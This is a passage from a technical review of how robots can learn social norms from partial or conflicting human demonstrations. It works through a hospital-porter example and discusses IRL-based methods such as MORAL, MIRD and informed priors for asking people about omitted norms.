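In another experiment, agents followed only some of the rules at any given time. The six agents learned from one another, and newcomers replaced the oldest. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new sample of rules to follow. Newcomers learned a ban on picking too many apples even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. But the group forgot the obligations it had started with, and lifespans of 600 steps didn't reliably prevent this. Each role had only two agents, so a newcomer could learn its role's duties from at most one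 other agent. Agents also abandoned an obligation halfway if it wasn't in their next sample, so others had even less to observe.

### How many violations can a rule survive?

Oldenburg and Tan's model doesn't estimate a separate compliance rate for each rule. The hospital's pooled trips show how such a rate would help with partial demonstrations. Without a rule about giving way, porters give way on 27% of trips. Suppose the learner expects a rate of c if the rule is in force. Each trip on which a porter gives way multiplies the odds that the rule exists by c/0.27, and each trip on which a porter doesn't multiplies them by (1 − c)/0.73. The learner keeps the rule if these factors raise its odds in the long run.

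| Compliance the learner expects (c) | Rule survives if observed compliance is above | 2 norms (61% observed) | 3 norms (50%) | 5 norms (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Only if nobody ever breaks it | No | No | No |
| 95% | 68% | No | No | No |
| 80% | 54% | Yes | No | No |
| 60% | 43% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Estimated for each rule | 27% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A learner that assumes everyone complies 95% of the time, as followers usually do, rejects the rule even with two norms. If it estimates the compliance rate, it keeps the rule until compliance falls to 27%, the rate that would occur without the rule. The robot can then follow the rule on every trip, although the staff follow it on only 61%, 50% or 41% of trips. Learning reward weights from pooled demonstrations does not allow this.

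The evidence builds up slowly when followers are few. The learner needs about 23 trips on average to go from 5% to 95% certainty with two norms, and about 134 with five. It needs somewhat more if it isn't given the rate in advance. It gets no evidence from Ruth's trips alone, because her compliance is exactly 27%.

A rule can also survive without being a norm. If porters gave way on 30% of trips instead of 27%, a few thousand trips would make the learner nearly certain that something was raising the rate. The cause could be a norm that about one porter in twenty follows or just one porter's habit, and compliance rates don't distinguish between the two.

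### Norms that don't apply to everyone

Demonstrators sometimes appear to ignore a norm when they are exempt from it. For example, a porter named Grace might carry urgent blood samples on half her trips and be exempt from giving way on those trips. She gives way on 95% of ordinary trips and 27% of urgent ones, or 61% overall. A learner that ignores urgency would estimate that she values the norm at 1.45, the same figure it gets from pooling Ruth and Omar. A learner given the urgency of each trip can recover the full value of 4 on ordinary trips.

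*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds this idea into IRL. The learner fits one reward function per norm, plus an activation function that scores how relevant each norm is in the current situation. The scores add up to one, and the robot acts on either the weighted sum of the rewards or the reward for the highest-scoring norm.

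They tested it on a simulated waiter who should approach guests who want a drink and keep away from the others. Computing time grew linearly with the number of guests for their method but exponentially for three standard IRL methods, which had to treat every combination of guests' wishes as a separate situation. In a harder task, a supply car had to meet a marathon runner only when the runner stopped to rest. With five possible stops, the method learned to help more reliably than Bayesian IRL from the same demonstrations.

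Guo and colleagues assume that demonstrators always follow the norms that apply. So if a porter doesn't give way, the learner must infer that the norm was inactive, and it may pick the wrong reason. Suppose it has six trips, some with lapses, and 20 irrelevant yes-or-no details about each trip, such as whether the lift was working. If each detail is true half the time, there is a 47% chance that at least one lines up perfectly with the lapses. With twelve trips, the chance falls to 1%. But if Ruth always works weekends and Omar never does, more trips won't stop the learner from inferring that patients have no right of way at weekends.

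Exceptions can also come to light after the robot has learned a rule. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) uses defeasible logical rules, which other rules can override. It looks for actions that seem best under its current policy but that the experts never take, then generalizes these into readable rules. In a traffic simulation, it learned to stay on the road and not to enter a junction on red. The researchers then added demonstrations in which drivers left the road to get round a pothole. Under hard constraints, the car would have been stuck. Symplex instead enforces rules through penalties, which are larger for newer rules, so the car learned to avoid the pothole by leaving the road, which carried a smaller penalty. A person can also point the system towards an exception.

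This demonstration uses one example and relies on the robot learning the exception after the rule. If the hospital's robot first learned to call out when a patient is about to fall, and only later to keep quiet at night, the newer rule would carry the larger penalty and the robot might stay silent.

Omar's noisy trips past the ward could reflect an exception or an omission, and labels help the learner tell which. If Ruth also makes noise in the same circumstances, there is probably an exception. If only Omar does, either he is ignoring the norm or his role exempts him. The learner can check for a role exemption by looking at how other people in his role behave.

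### What people demand of one another

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm by its prevalence (how commonly people follow it) and its normative demand (how strongly they insist that others follow it). Demand ranges from "it is suggested" to "it is required". The two usually go together, but strong demand can persist while compliance declines, and people may widely follow a norm because it benefits them, even if they barely insist on it. The compliance rates and reward weights above are at best evidence of prevalence, so the hospital needs other evidence of demand.

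An action can suggest a norm when it burdens the person doing it and benefits someone else. The paper's example is a queue for ice cream. Everybody would rather be served at once, so people who wait are probably following a norm. When Omar stops a heavy trolley, he loses time and a patient benefits, so stopping is more likely to reflect a norm than his whistling is.

Criticism is more direct evidence, and it can come from people who break the norm themselves. After twenty of Ruth's trips, the learner in the earlier example gave a 40% chance that she values giving way but ignores it and a 60% chance that she doesn't value it, and more trips could not help it tell which was true. Suppose that when she sees a visitor block a patient's path, she objects 30% of the time if she values the norm and 3% of the time if she doesn't. A single objection raises the chance that she values it from 40% to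 87%. If she instead watches five such incidents without comment, the chance falls to 12%.

People seem to reason in a similar way. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 people about a diner who leaves a tray on the table. Seeing this made participants less confident that there was a norm of returning trays. If an onlooker then asked the diner to return it, participants' confidence rose again. The pattern was the same for littering. The norms were familiar, and many participants were sure of them from the start, so the study is weaker evidence of how people learn unfamiliar norms.

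*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) avoided this problem by inventing societies with unfamiliar acts such as "daxing". In the first study, 358 participants judged an act to be more wrong when an authority punished it than when the authority let it pass. The effect was much smaller when participants were told that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed the act was harmless tended to conclude the authority was biased. So a robot that learns from criticism should consider who is criticizing whom, because a supervisor who scolds Omar for everything provides little evidence about any particular norm.

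A sanction also informs everyone who sees it or hears about it, as *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasizes. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gave software agents access to a public record of all sanctions. In one game, the agents grew berries of three colours and could punish each other with a beam. The berries ripened faster when one colour dominated. Each agent trained a classifier to predict what the group would punish, and earned a bonus for punishing in line with those predictions. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more in total than groups without it.

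Some groups settled on blue, although every agent preferred either red or green. Sanctions therefore show what a group demands, which may not be good for anyone. In a second game, agents that learned only from sanctions they had seen firsthand did better than agents without a classifier, but worse than agents with the public record.

Vinitsky and colleagues count every missed opportunity to punish as approval, and their classifier labels behaviour as disapproved only if it predicts that the behaviour will be punished at least half the time. If hospital staff object 30% of the time when someone blocks a patient, this classifier would label blocking patients as approved. Comparing that 30% with how often staff object to harmless behaviour would work better for the hospital.

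Sanctions become scarce when everyone complies. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after a while because the group's early gains otherwise faded. They suggest this may be because once a behaviour disappears, nobody punishes it and the classifier stops labelling it as wrong. Partial adherence helps here because the norms that porters often break give others the most occasions to object.

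Current AI agents may not be able to use this evidence. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models can pick up the norms of an unfamiliar community. The agents learned only from their own violations, not from other agents' compliance or violations. Training them to predict which actions were allowed, for themselves and for others, helped somewhat but hardly improved their ability to learn from what others did. A hospital robot with the same weakness would learn nothing from watching a visitor block a patient, and might have to block one itself to learn the norm.

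## How should separately learned norms be combined?

Suppose the hospital has labelled recordings and the learner has correctly inferred what each porter's behaviour expresses. Ruth values quiet at 4 and giving way at 0, while Omar values quiet at 0 and giving way at 4. The robot can act on only one set of values, so the hospital has to merge them, and the result depends mostly on how the hospital treats the zeros.

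### The average or the largest value

The hospital could average each norm's value across the porters. With K norms and K porters who each follow a different one, each norm's average value is 4/K. Once there are more than four norms, that average is less than the 1 a porter loses by complying, so the robot follows none of them.

Alternatively, the hospital could take the largest value that any porter places on each norm. Every norm then stays at 4, however many there are.

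Averaging counts each zero as a judgement that the norm is worthless and weighs it against Omar's judgement that it is worth 4. The largest-value rule ignores zeros because it does not count them as judgements. An intermediate rule would weight each zero by q, the chance that it reflects real indifference, giving a norm with one follower a value of 4/(1 + (K − 1)q). In the earlier example, the learner estimated that chance at 60% after twenty of Ruth's trips.

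| Norms and porters | Average | Zeros counted at 60% | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.18 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 4 |

The largest-value rule can mistake one person's habit for a norm. Suppose Omar also whistles, and whistling is worth 3 to him. None of the other porters whistle, so the recordings look just as they would if whistling were a norm that only Omar followed. The robot would whistle wherever it didn't have to keep quiet. The rule also ignores objections. If Ruth thought giving way did harm and valued it at −4, the largest value would still be Omar's 4.

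With many porters, the rule also picks up chance behavior. Suppose nobody values a practice and it takes as much effort as the norms. It would look worth the robot's effort if a porter happened to do it on more than half of 20 trips. The chance of this is 0.7% for a single porter, but about 50% for at least one porter in 100. Such a fluke would hardly affect averaging. The hospital could require each norm to have at least two followers, but with only Ruth and Omar to learn from, that would remove giving way as well as the whistling.

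### Keeping every candidate

The learner could stay uncertain instead of choosing a rule. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies how to combine two conflicting learned reward functions. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said so to impress her friends, or she may eat cake in moments of weakness. Multiplying the likelihoods from the two sources, as Bayes' rule would, is unreliable if the learner has the wrong model of one source, because every possible reward is then very unlikely according to one source or the other. The researchers want the learner to consider a broader range of rewards while it learns more.

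In one model, each weight in each source has some chance of being wrong, independently of the other source. If errors are rare and the sources disagree about a weight, one of them is probably right. The candidates are then all the reward functions that take each weight from one source or the other. For Ruth's (4, 0) and Omar's (0, 4), the candidates are (4, 4), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0). This set contains the reward the hospital wants, although neither porter's behaviour expresses it.

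The set also contains (0, 0), and nothing in it favours any one candidate. If all four are equally likely, each norm has an expected value of 2, the same as the average. Keeping the candidates therefore helps only if the robot uses its uncertainty, for example by asking a question or avoiding actions it can't undo. K disputed norms give 2^K candidates, and each norm has a value of 0 in half of them.

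Partial demonstrations also don't fit the assumption that errors are rare. If there are five norms, Ruth's values omit four. If Omar is the only other source, both porters and every candidate have a zero for three of the norms.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list four properties that the range of candidates should ideally have:

1. It includes every reward that takes each weight from either source.
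2. It includes intermediate trade-offs. If one source suggests that Alice wants the cheapest flight ($1, nine hours) and the other that she wants the fastest ($9, one hour), her assistant should also consider the one that takes five hours and costs $2.
3. It is informative about behaviour. In the strongest version, if both sources lead to the same result on some feature, so does every candidate.
4. It is balanced, so that the candidates lead to each source's behaviour about equally often.

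The first property calls for a wide range and the third for a narrow one. None of the seven methods compared has all four properties if the third is taken in its strongest form.

Averaging lacks the third property, which matters for norms that people follow even though their rewards don't reflect them. Suppose Ruth's favourite route is the quietest and Omar's is the best for letting patients pass, and both happen to avoid the day room. A third route that is fairly quiet and fairly good for letting patients pass could have the highest average, even if it goes through the day room. The paper gives a similar abstract example.

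The researchers' own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), produces each candidate in three steps.

1. It picks a share b at random between 0 and 1.
2. It simulates a batch of trajectories. A share b of them come from an agent that pursues the first reward, and the rest from one that pursues the second.
3. It fits one reward function to the whole batch by maximum causal entropy IRL.

MIRD therefore deliberately pools the two sources in varying proportions. Because this form of IRL matches feature averages, the behaviour under each candidate is a blend of the two sources' behaviours. If the sources behave the same way on some feature, the blend does too, so MIRD has the third property in its strongest form. The researchers also prove that the behaviour under any candidate earns at least as much true reward as the worse of the two sources.

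That guarantee is of little use in the hospital. Each porter's two compliance rates, 95% and 27%, add up to 122%, and so do those of every blend of the two porters, but the hospital wants 95% on both. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates the trajectories from all four candidates instead of the two sources, so it can recover (4, 4), but it satisfies only the weakest version of the third property.

The researchers tested the methods in a simulated kitchen, where a robot could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but could not undo any step. Its planning method discouraged actions that would leave it less able to satisfy the candidate rewards later. One source's reward was 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other's was the opposite, and both gave 1 for pasta. With MIRD, the robot made dough, which both cake and toast required. With the methods that keep every candidate, it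 left the flour unused, because one candidate gave no reward for cake or toast and therefore favoured pasta.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the robot should leave the flour alone if individual weights may be wrong, and make dough if the sources can be trusted about behaviour. The experiment can't show which assumption is better. In another test, the sources' numbers differed greatly in size. The larger numbers were least likely to decide the outcome under MIRD and MIRD-IF, though these methods sometimes led the robot to do nothing. The tests covered only this toy environment, and the researchers left to future work the idea of using the candidates to choose questions.

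Caution is more useful in the hospital than in the kitchen because complying with a norm in the hospital rarely rules anything out. Ignoring a norm that matters loses 3, while complying with one that doesn't loses 1. A robot that minimized its largest possible loss would therefore follow both norms without knowing which candidate was right. But in a corridor so narrow that complying has a penalty of 3, ignoring a norm that matters would lose 1 and complying with one that doesn't would lose 3, so the same robot would follow neither.

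### Letting a person set the weights

Peschl and colleagues leave the weighting to a person. Their method, MORAL, uses adversarial IRL to learn a separate reward function for each expert from demonstrations labelled with the expert who gave them. Adversarial IRL trains two neural networks together, one to imitate the expert and the other to tell the imitation from the real demonstrations. The second network contains a score for each action, which becomes the expert's reward function.

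The learned rewards may have very different scales, so the method divides each one by the imitator's average total reward under it. The robot then optimizes a weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, where rᵢ is expert i's reward. The method infers the weights from a person's judgments about which of two trajectories is better. It models the person as Boltzmann-rational, with the weighted sum as their reward.

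Each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less. The robot trains on the average of the plausible weights and generates new trajectories. The method then picks the pair of these trajectories whose answer should narrow down the weights most, and the cycle repeats.

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about what the robot ends up doing. Suppose the weights are fixed, none is negative and they add up to one. If the robot maximizes the weighted reward plus a bonus for randomness, its policy π is the one that minimizes

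w₁D(π ‖ p₁) + w₂D(π ‖ p₂) + …

Here pᵢ is the distribution over trajectories that maximum entropy IRL assigns to expert i, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. So the robot's behaviour is the closest compromise between the experts, and the weights determine how much closeness to each expert counts.

In the hospital, the log-odds of complying with a norm are 3 for a porter who follows it and −1 for one who doesn't. The compromise takes the weighted average of these two values.

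| Weight on Ruth's reward | Weight on Omar's reward | Keeps quiet | Gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 73% |

No choice of weights gives 95% on both, because the method treats Ruth's failure to give way as behaviour worth staying close to.

The problem gets worse with more norms. MORAL aims for Pareto-optimal behaviour, meaning that no alternative would score higher on one expert's reward without scoring lower on another's. With five norms and five porters, a trip that keeps every norm gives each porter 4 − 5 = −1, and a trip that keeps none gives each porter 0. Keeping every norm is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and no answers to the robot's questions could lead MORAL to it. Maximising the lowest reward any porter receives would not help either, since keeping no norms is also best by that standard.

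Adding the porters' rewards together would count effort more than once, because each porter's reward includes the effort of following the other porters' norms. If the hospital could separate each norm's value from the effort, it could add the values and count the effort once. This separation is easy in the four-number hospital, but a neural network that gives one score per action doesn't provide the separate values.

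### What the MORAL experiments show

In the experiment described earlier, one simulated expert helped people, another cleaned tiles, and both avoided vases. The robot also received a hand-written reward of 1 for each delivery. The grid held 12 delivery points, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases. The researchers tried every combination of priorities from 1 to 3 for delivering, helping and cleaning, with 25 comparisons per run. Most of the robots came close to the requested ratio.

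The comparisons ignored vases, but some of the robots avoided them anyway because both experts had. As deliveries got more weight, the robots broke more vases, since the hand-written reward ignored vases. The hospital would face the same risk if it added a delivery reward that left out the norms. If that reward had 80% of the weight, even a norm that Ruth and Omar both valued at 4 would count for only 0.8, less than the effort of complying.

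In another test, the researchers removed the delivery reward and always preferred the trajectory with more broken vases. The number of broken vases still fell during training, because both learned rewards penalized breaking them and no mixture of the two could encourage it. Peschl and colleagues note that this protection requires every learned reward to lead to safe behaviour. It therefore doesn't cover a norm that one of the rewards omits. Someone hostile to patients could shift all the weight to Ruth's reward, and the robot would mostly stop giving way.

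The researchers also compared MORAL with a method that learns a reward from comparisons alone. In this task, a robot had 75 steps to rescue six lost people and spend as long as possible at a fire extinguisher.

| Method | Comparisons | People saved | Steps at the extinguisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 25 | 5.76 | 40.1 |
| Comparisons alone | 1,000 | 5.62 | 12.3 |

MORAL also had 50 demonstrations of rescuing people and a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher, while the other method had neither. So the result shows that demonstrations can replace a great many comparisons, but not that MORAL is better at finding trade-offs. In the delivery task, the other method received 5,000 comparisons and failed to learn to avoid vases in two of three settings. Those comparisons favoured trajectories close to what MORAL had achieved, so the other method had little chance of doing better than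 MORAL.

When the researchers made a tenth of the simulated answers random, the robots' priorities moved sharply away from the requested ratio, so real people's inconsistency could matter a lot.

The rescue task resembles an earlier one in Peschl's (2021) *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Ten human demonstrations showed an agent heading for lost workers and neglecting its main task. The agent learned to do both when the demonstrations had a weight of 0.1 and a hand-written reward for the main task had a weight of 0.9. Partial demonstrations like these are the easiest kind to handle, because the designer knew what was missing and could supply it. Peschl assumed that the demonstrated norms were consistent and left conflicting norms to later work, which became MORAL.

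### Switching between policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, point out that a designer can combine objectives by merging the data, the rewards or the finished policies. They merged policies so that an observer could see which one was in control at each moment.

They tested this on the video game Pac-Man, in which a player can sometimes earn points by eating ghosts. One policy maximized the score. The other came from program-generated demonstrations that avoided eating ghosts. At each step, a third component chose between the policies based on the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The researchers trained this component on a weighted sum of the score and the reward learned from the demonstrations, and set the weight by hand. When the learned reward's weight was 0.215 or less, the player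 ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. At moderate weights, it played for points until a ghost became edible, then switched to the ghost-avoiding policy.

A robot that switched between porters, copying Ruth at ward doors and Omar near patients, would comply with each norm 95% of the time, which no blend of their behaviour can achieve. But it needs a way to choose whom to copy. If it chose by the average of the porters' rewards, then with five norms complying would have a net value of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so at each decision it would copy a porter who ignored the norm. The robot would also have nobody suitable to copy when a patient was standing at a ward door, because no porter reliably follows both norms.

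Noothigattu and colleagues expect real demonstrations to come from people with different versions of the norms, and leave that case to future work. They also suggest learning the weight from demonstrations instead of setting it by hand, though the weight would then depend once more on how many people omitted the norm.

### Learning the values of groups

More recent methods try to separate what a norm rewards from how much each person cares about it. *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, gives each expert a reward with several components. The learner is pushed towards a "reward consensus" by a penalty on differences between the experts' rewards. It attributes the remaining differences in behaviour to how the experts weigh the components. The researchers report that the method transfers to preferences that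 no demonstrator had. It also includes a network that predicts the preferences behind unlabelled demonstrations.

For Ruth and Omar, the shared components would ideally be quiet and giving way. Ruth's preferences would then be (1, 0) and Omar's (0, 1). The hospital could ask for a robot with a preference for both, though somebody still has to choose the robot's preferences. The consensus penalty should help with omissions, because Ruth's trips carry no information about a component she gives no weight to, and the learner can learn that component from Omar's trips.

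Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the values separately from the weights people give them. For each pair of trajectories, they ask people directly which one better serves a particular value and which one they prefer overall. The learner uses the answers about particular values to fit one reward per value, shared by everyone. It uses the overall preferences to sort people into groups and learn a set of weights for each group.

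This could help the hospital because Ruth can recognize that stopping for a patient is more considerate, even if she wouldn't stop for one. Her answers would help the robot learn what giving way involves, which it can't learn from her trips.

The tests of the method used simulated people. In a firefighting task, 15 people weighed professional conduct against saving lives in five ways. In a driving task, 28 people weighed speed of arrival, safety and comfort in 14 ways. The learned groups matched people's overall preferences on 96.8% of new comparisons in the first task and 90.8% in the second. An earlier method, adapted for these tests, matched them on 92.2% and 89.0%. The new method usually found four groups of firefighters and between four and six groups of drivers, so it grouped together some people who had different weights.

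In this model, every weight is above zero, so it can't represent someone who is completely indifferent to a norm or opposes it. It also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of fairness, which can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) acknowledges that a shared meaning may not exist in multicultural societies. In its study of travel choices, the groups also reflected people's reasons for travelling, such as shopping or business, so a group's weights may partly describe those reasons.

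Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues produce a separate policy for each group and don't merge them. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) similarly builds a range of compromises from two experts' data and lets the user pick one. Having several policies works well when each person can have a different outcome. Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as a future use of their method, since some patients accept severe side effects for a longer life and others don't, while the same clinical limits apply to all. But the patients and staff who share the hospital's corridors can't each have a different outcome, because they all encounter the same robot.

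### Omissions and real conflicts

Before looking for a compromise, the hospital should check whether the norms actually conflict. It can compare how well a robot does on each norm when it follows both with how well it does when it follows only that one. If the results are about the same, the hospital doesn't need a trade-off. It only needs to know whether the zeros are omissions and whether each norm is worth the effort. Being quiet and giving way usually don't conflict because they affect different decisions. Helping and cleaning do conflict in the MORAL experiment, because 50 steps aren't enough for everything. Even if both experts had cared about both tasks, the robot would have needed to know which to prioritize.

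Quiet and giving way conflict when stopping for a patient at a ward door would make the tray rattle. Omar stops and Ruth carries on quietly, but neither choice shows what someone who cared about both norms would do. The largest-value rule gives 4 for each norm, but this tie is weak evidence that they matter equally, because the learner measures each value against the porter's own effort. If stopping a heavy trolley reduced Omar's reward by 2 instead of 1, the same 95% compliance would imply that he valued giving way at 5, and the robot would stop. Recordings of a porter who followed both norms and often met this situation would be better evidence about the trade-off.

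If Ruth believes that nobody should give way, we can't tell from recordings whether she or Omar is right, and averaging only produces a compromise between their views.

Peschl and colleagues accept that technical methods alone can't settle which values a system should have, and MORAL relies on one person to choose the trade-off. That person may also omit norms. If the hospital asked Ruth to compare trips and she considered only noise, her answers would shift the weight towards her own reward, and the robot would give way less often. The ward manager might do better but would still have to answer many questions about norms that don't conflict. If the hospital first filled in the norms each demonstrator omitted, it would need a decision about the patient at the ward door, but not about keeping quiet in an empty corridor.

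## What should the learner ask about an omitted norm?

A ward manager who thinks about only some norms while comparing trips will leave the same kind of gap as Ruth does. The robot can try to prevent this by saying which norm to think about. Ruth's ordinary trips fit two explanations equally well, that she overlooks patients' right of way and that she doesn't value it, but the predictions differ once she is thinking about patients. She should then give way 95% of the time if the norm is worth 4 to her, but only 27% of the time if it is worth nothing.

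After her ordinary trips, the learner's estimate of the chance that she values the norm is 40%. If the robot then asks her to think about patients and she gives way on the first trip, the estimate rises to 70%. After three such trips, it is 97%. If she doesn't give way on the first trip after the robot asks, the estimate falls from 40% to 4%.

This assumes that the request directs Ruth's attention without telling her what to do. If she would give way 60% of the time even if she didn't value the norm, because she thinks the robot wants her to, then three trips on which she gives way would raise the chance that she values it only to 73%.

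### Asking for another demonstration

Merker and colleagues tested requests of this kind. Once the variance method has picked out a neglected feature, the robot says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then looks for the reward weights θ that maximize

ln P(old demonstrations | θ, β_old) + ln P(new demonstrations | θ, β_new)

Both terms use the same reward weights but different attention weights. β_old is low for the neglected feature and high for the others, and β_new is the reverse.

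Suppose Ruth values both norms at 4. She makes 20 ordinary trips on which she ignores patients, then five on which she thinks only about patients and forgets about noise. If she complies at the expected rates, the learner estimates these values.

| Data and model | Quiet | Giving way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trips only | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| All trips, same attention weights | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| All trips, separate attention weights | 4.00 | 4.00 |

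If the learner uses the same attention weights for all trips, the new trips do more harm than good. The robot still doesn't give way, because the value it places on doing so, 0.62, is less than the effort of complying. It also gives less weight to quiet than before.

In the user study, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed set that neglected the distance to either a person or a laptop. They measured the change in reward on a scale where the best and worst test trajectories differ by 1.

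| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed how it would do the task | −0.016 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative, but the effect is small and seems to come mostly from the attention weights. The researchers used separate weights only when the robot had named the feature, because otherwise it couldn't know what people were attending to. Without separate weights, the demonstrations of the named feature lowered the reward by 0.017. When all three conditions used separate weights, they no longer differed significantly. So the explanation mainly helped the learner interpret the demonstrations. People's average distance from the named object hardly changed, although they became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named.

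The request was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants moved closer to demonstrate a safe working distance, while others stayed as far away as they could. Similarly, a porter told that the robot is uncertain about patients might stop for them or take another corridor. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

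### Asking for a choice

Someone who omitted a norm because it is hard to follow with a full tray may struggle to follow it in another demonstration. In their later method, Merker and colleagues instead show the person two trajectories and ask which is better. Ruth can pick the trip that gives the patient right of way even if she couldn't have carried it out herself.

What the robot believes before its first question strongly affects how many answers it needs. Suppose it starts with even odds that giving way is worth 4 or 0 to Ruth, then sees her give way five times in 20 trips. If it assumes she was attending to everything, it becomes almost certain that the value is 0, and it then needs 28 answers in a row in favour of giving way to return to even odds. If it instead ignores what the trips seem to show about this norm, three such answers make it 98% sure that the value is 4.

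The method therefore corrects the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. It summarizes them as a normal distribution over the weights,

P(θ) ∝ exp(−½ (θ − m)ᵀ Λ (θ − m))

where m is the mean and Λ is the precision, which is high when the robot is confident. It then changes m and Λ according to the kind of feature. The result is called the informed prior.

| Feature | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
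| Well shown in the demonstrations | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Omitted | 0 | 0, so the prior is flat and favours no weight |
| Irrelevant to the task | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

As in MORAL, the robot chooses the most informative pair of trajectories to ask about. It is now most uncertain about the omitted features, so it tends to pick pairs that differ on those. It can also name the omitted feature and ask the person to focus on it. It then interprets the answer with an attention weight of 0 on every other feature.

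Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, with 20 choices of one or two neglected features. On average, the informed prior led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the arm carried a sharp utensil past a person, and the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed. A version that corrected only the irrelevant features gained less, so much of the benefit came from discarding what the demonstrations seemed to show about the neglected features.

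In a second study, another 12 people watched simulated trajectories of a coffee cup and answered ten questions on each of two tasks. The researchers varied whether the robot used the informed prior and whether it named the neglected feature. Using the prior and naming the feature improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and each helped more when combined with the other. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and cut the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale, though participants' rankings showed no significant preference for it.

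Making choices was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations had been for people in the first study (4 versus 32 out of 100), but the difference in overall workload was not significant.

### What the answers leave out

In the simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that named it improved quickly and then got worse. Its questions taught it about that feature but not about how to balance it with the others. The method also limits the overall size of the weights, so as one grows, the rest have to shrink. If the weight on giving way rises to 0.8 on this scale, the weight on quiet can't exceed 0.6, even though no answer was about quiet.

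Similarly, if Ruth thinks only about patients, she will prefer a robot that stops for a patient at a ward door, however much noise stopping makes. To learn whether stopping is worth the noise of a rattling tray, the robot has to ask her to consider both norms. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues propose widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when or how much to widen it.

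Neither study shows whether people care about an omitted norm that nobody has told them about, or what happens when the robot asks about the wrong norm, and these may be the hardest parts of the problem. The researchers told participants all the objectives in advance, including keeping away from the laptop and from people, and the robot always named the feature that was missing. In the second study, even the neglectful demonstrations came from a simulated person. The results are still good evidence that a reminder helps people express an aim they already have.

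Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all. Ruth might say yes out of politeness. If she would say yes 95% of the time when she values the norm and 50% of the time when she doesn't, a yes raises the chance that she values it from 40% to only 56%, while a no lowers it to 6%. Accepting "I don't know" as an answer also helps. In simulations for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a learner that asked about features directly did slightly better when users could skip questions they were unsure about.

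The wording should depend on whether the hospital wants to know Ruth's own values or the norm. The learner can ask "Does this matter to you?" to find out about her values, and "Would people here object if the robot didn't do it?" to find out about the norm, which she may know even if she doesn't care about it herself.

### Whom to ask

Ruth's answer about giving way is more informative than Omar's, because he would probably favour it whether it was a norm or only his habit. If Ruth wants the robot to give way even though she didn't, giving way is probably a norm that she omitted. If the robot asks her about Omar's whistling, she will probably say that it needn't whistle, which would suggest that whistling is only his habit. So asking people who don't follow a practice can help the learner tell a norm from a habit, which their trips alone can't do.

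Most research on choosing whom to ask is about how reliable each teacher is. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, describe a learner that decides at each step whether to act or pay for an answer, and which teacher to pay. On a task of recommending research papers, this learner did better than learners that asked questions for a fixed period and then acted.

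The teachers in this model differ in cost and in how often they make mistakes, but they all share the same values. Freedman and colleagues leave differing values out of scope. If everyone valued giving way at 4, even a completely careless porter would give way half the time, so no level of carelessness explains Ruth's 27%. A learner built on this model would treat Ruth as a useless source on giving way and ask Omar instead.

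Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do allow for different values. They assume a limited budget for human answers, with an AI model predicting the remaining ones from people's profiles. A question's priority is roughly

expected gain in accuracy × the person's importance × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

where U measures how accurately the data already represent that person, ε is a small constant, and ρ sets how strongly to favour people whom the data represent badly. In one setting they tested (ε = 0.5, ρ = −5), a question to someone with a U of 0.6 counts about four times as much as an equally informative question to someone with a U of 0.9.

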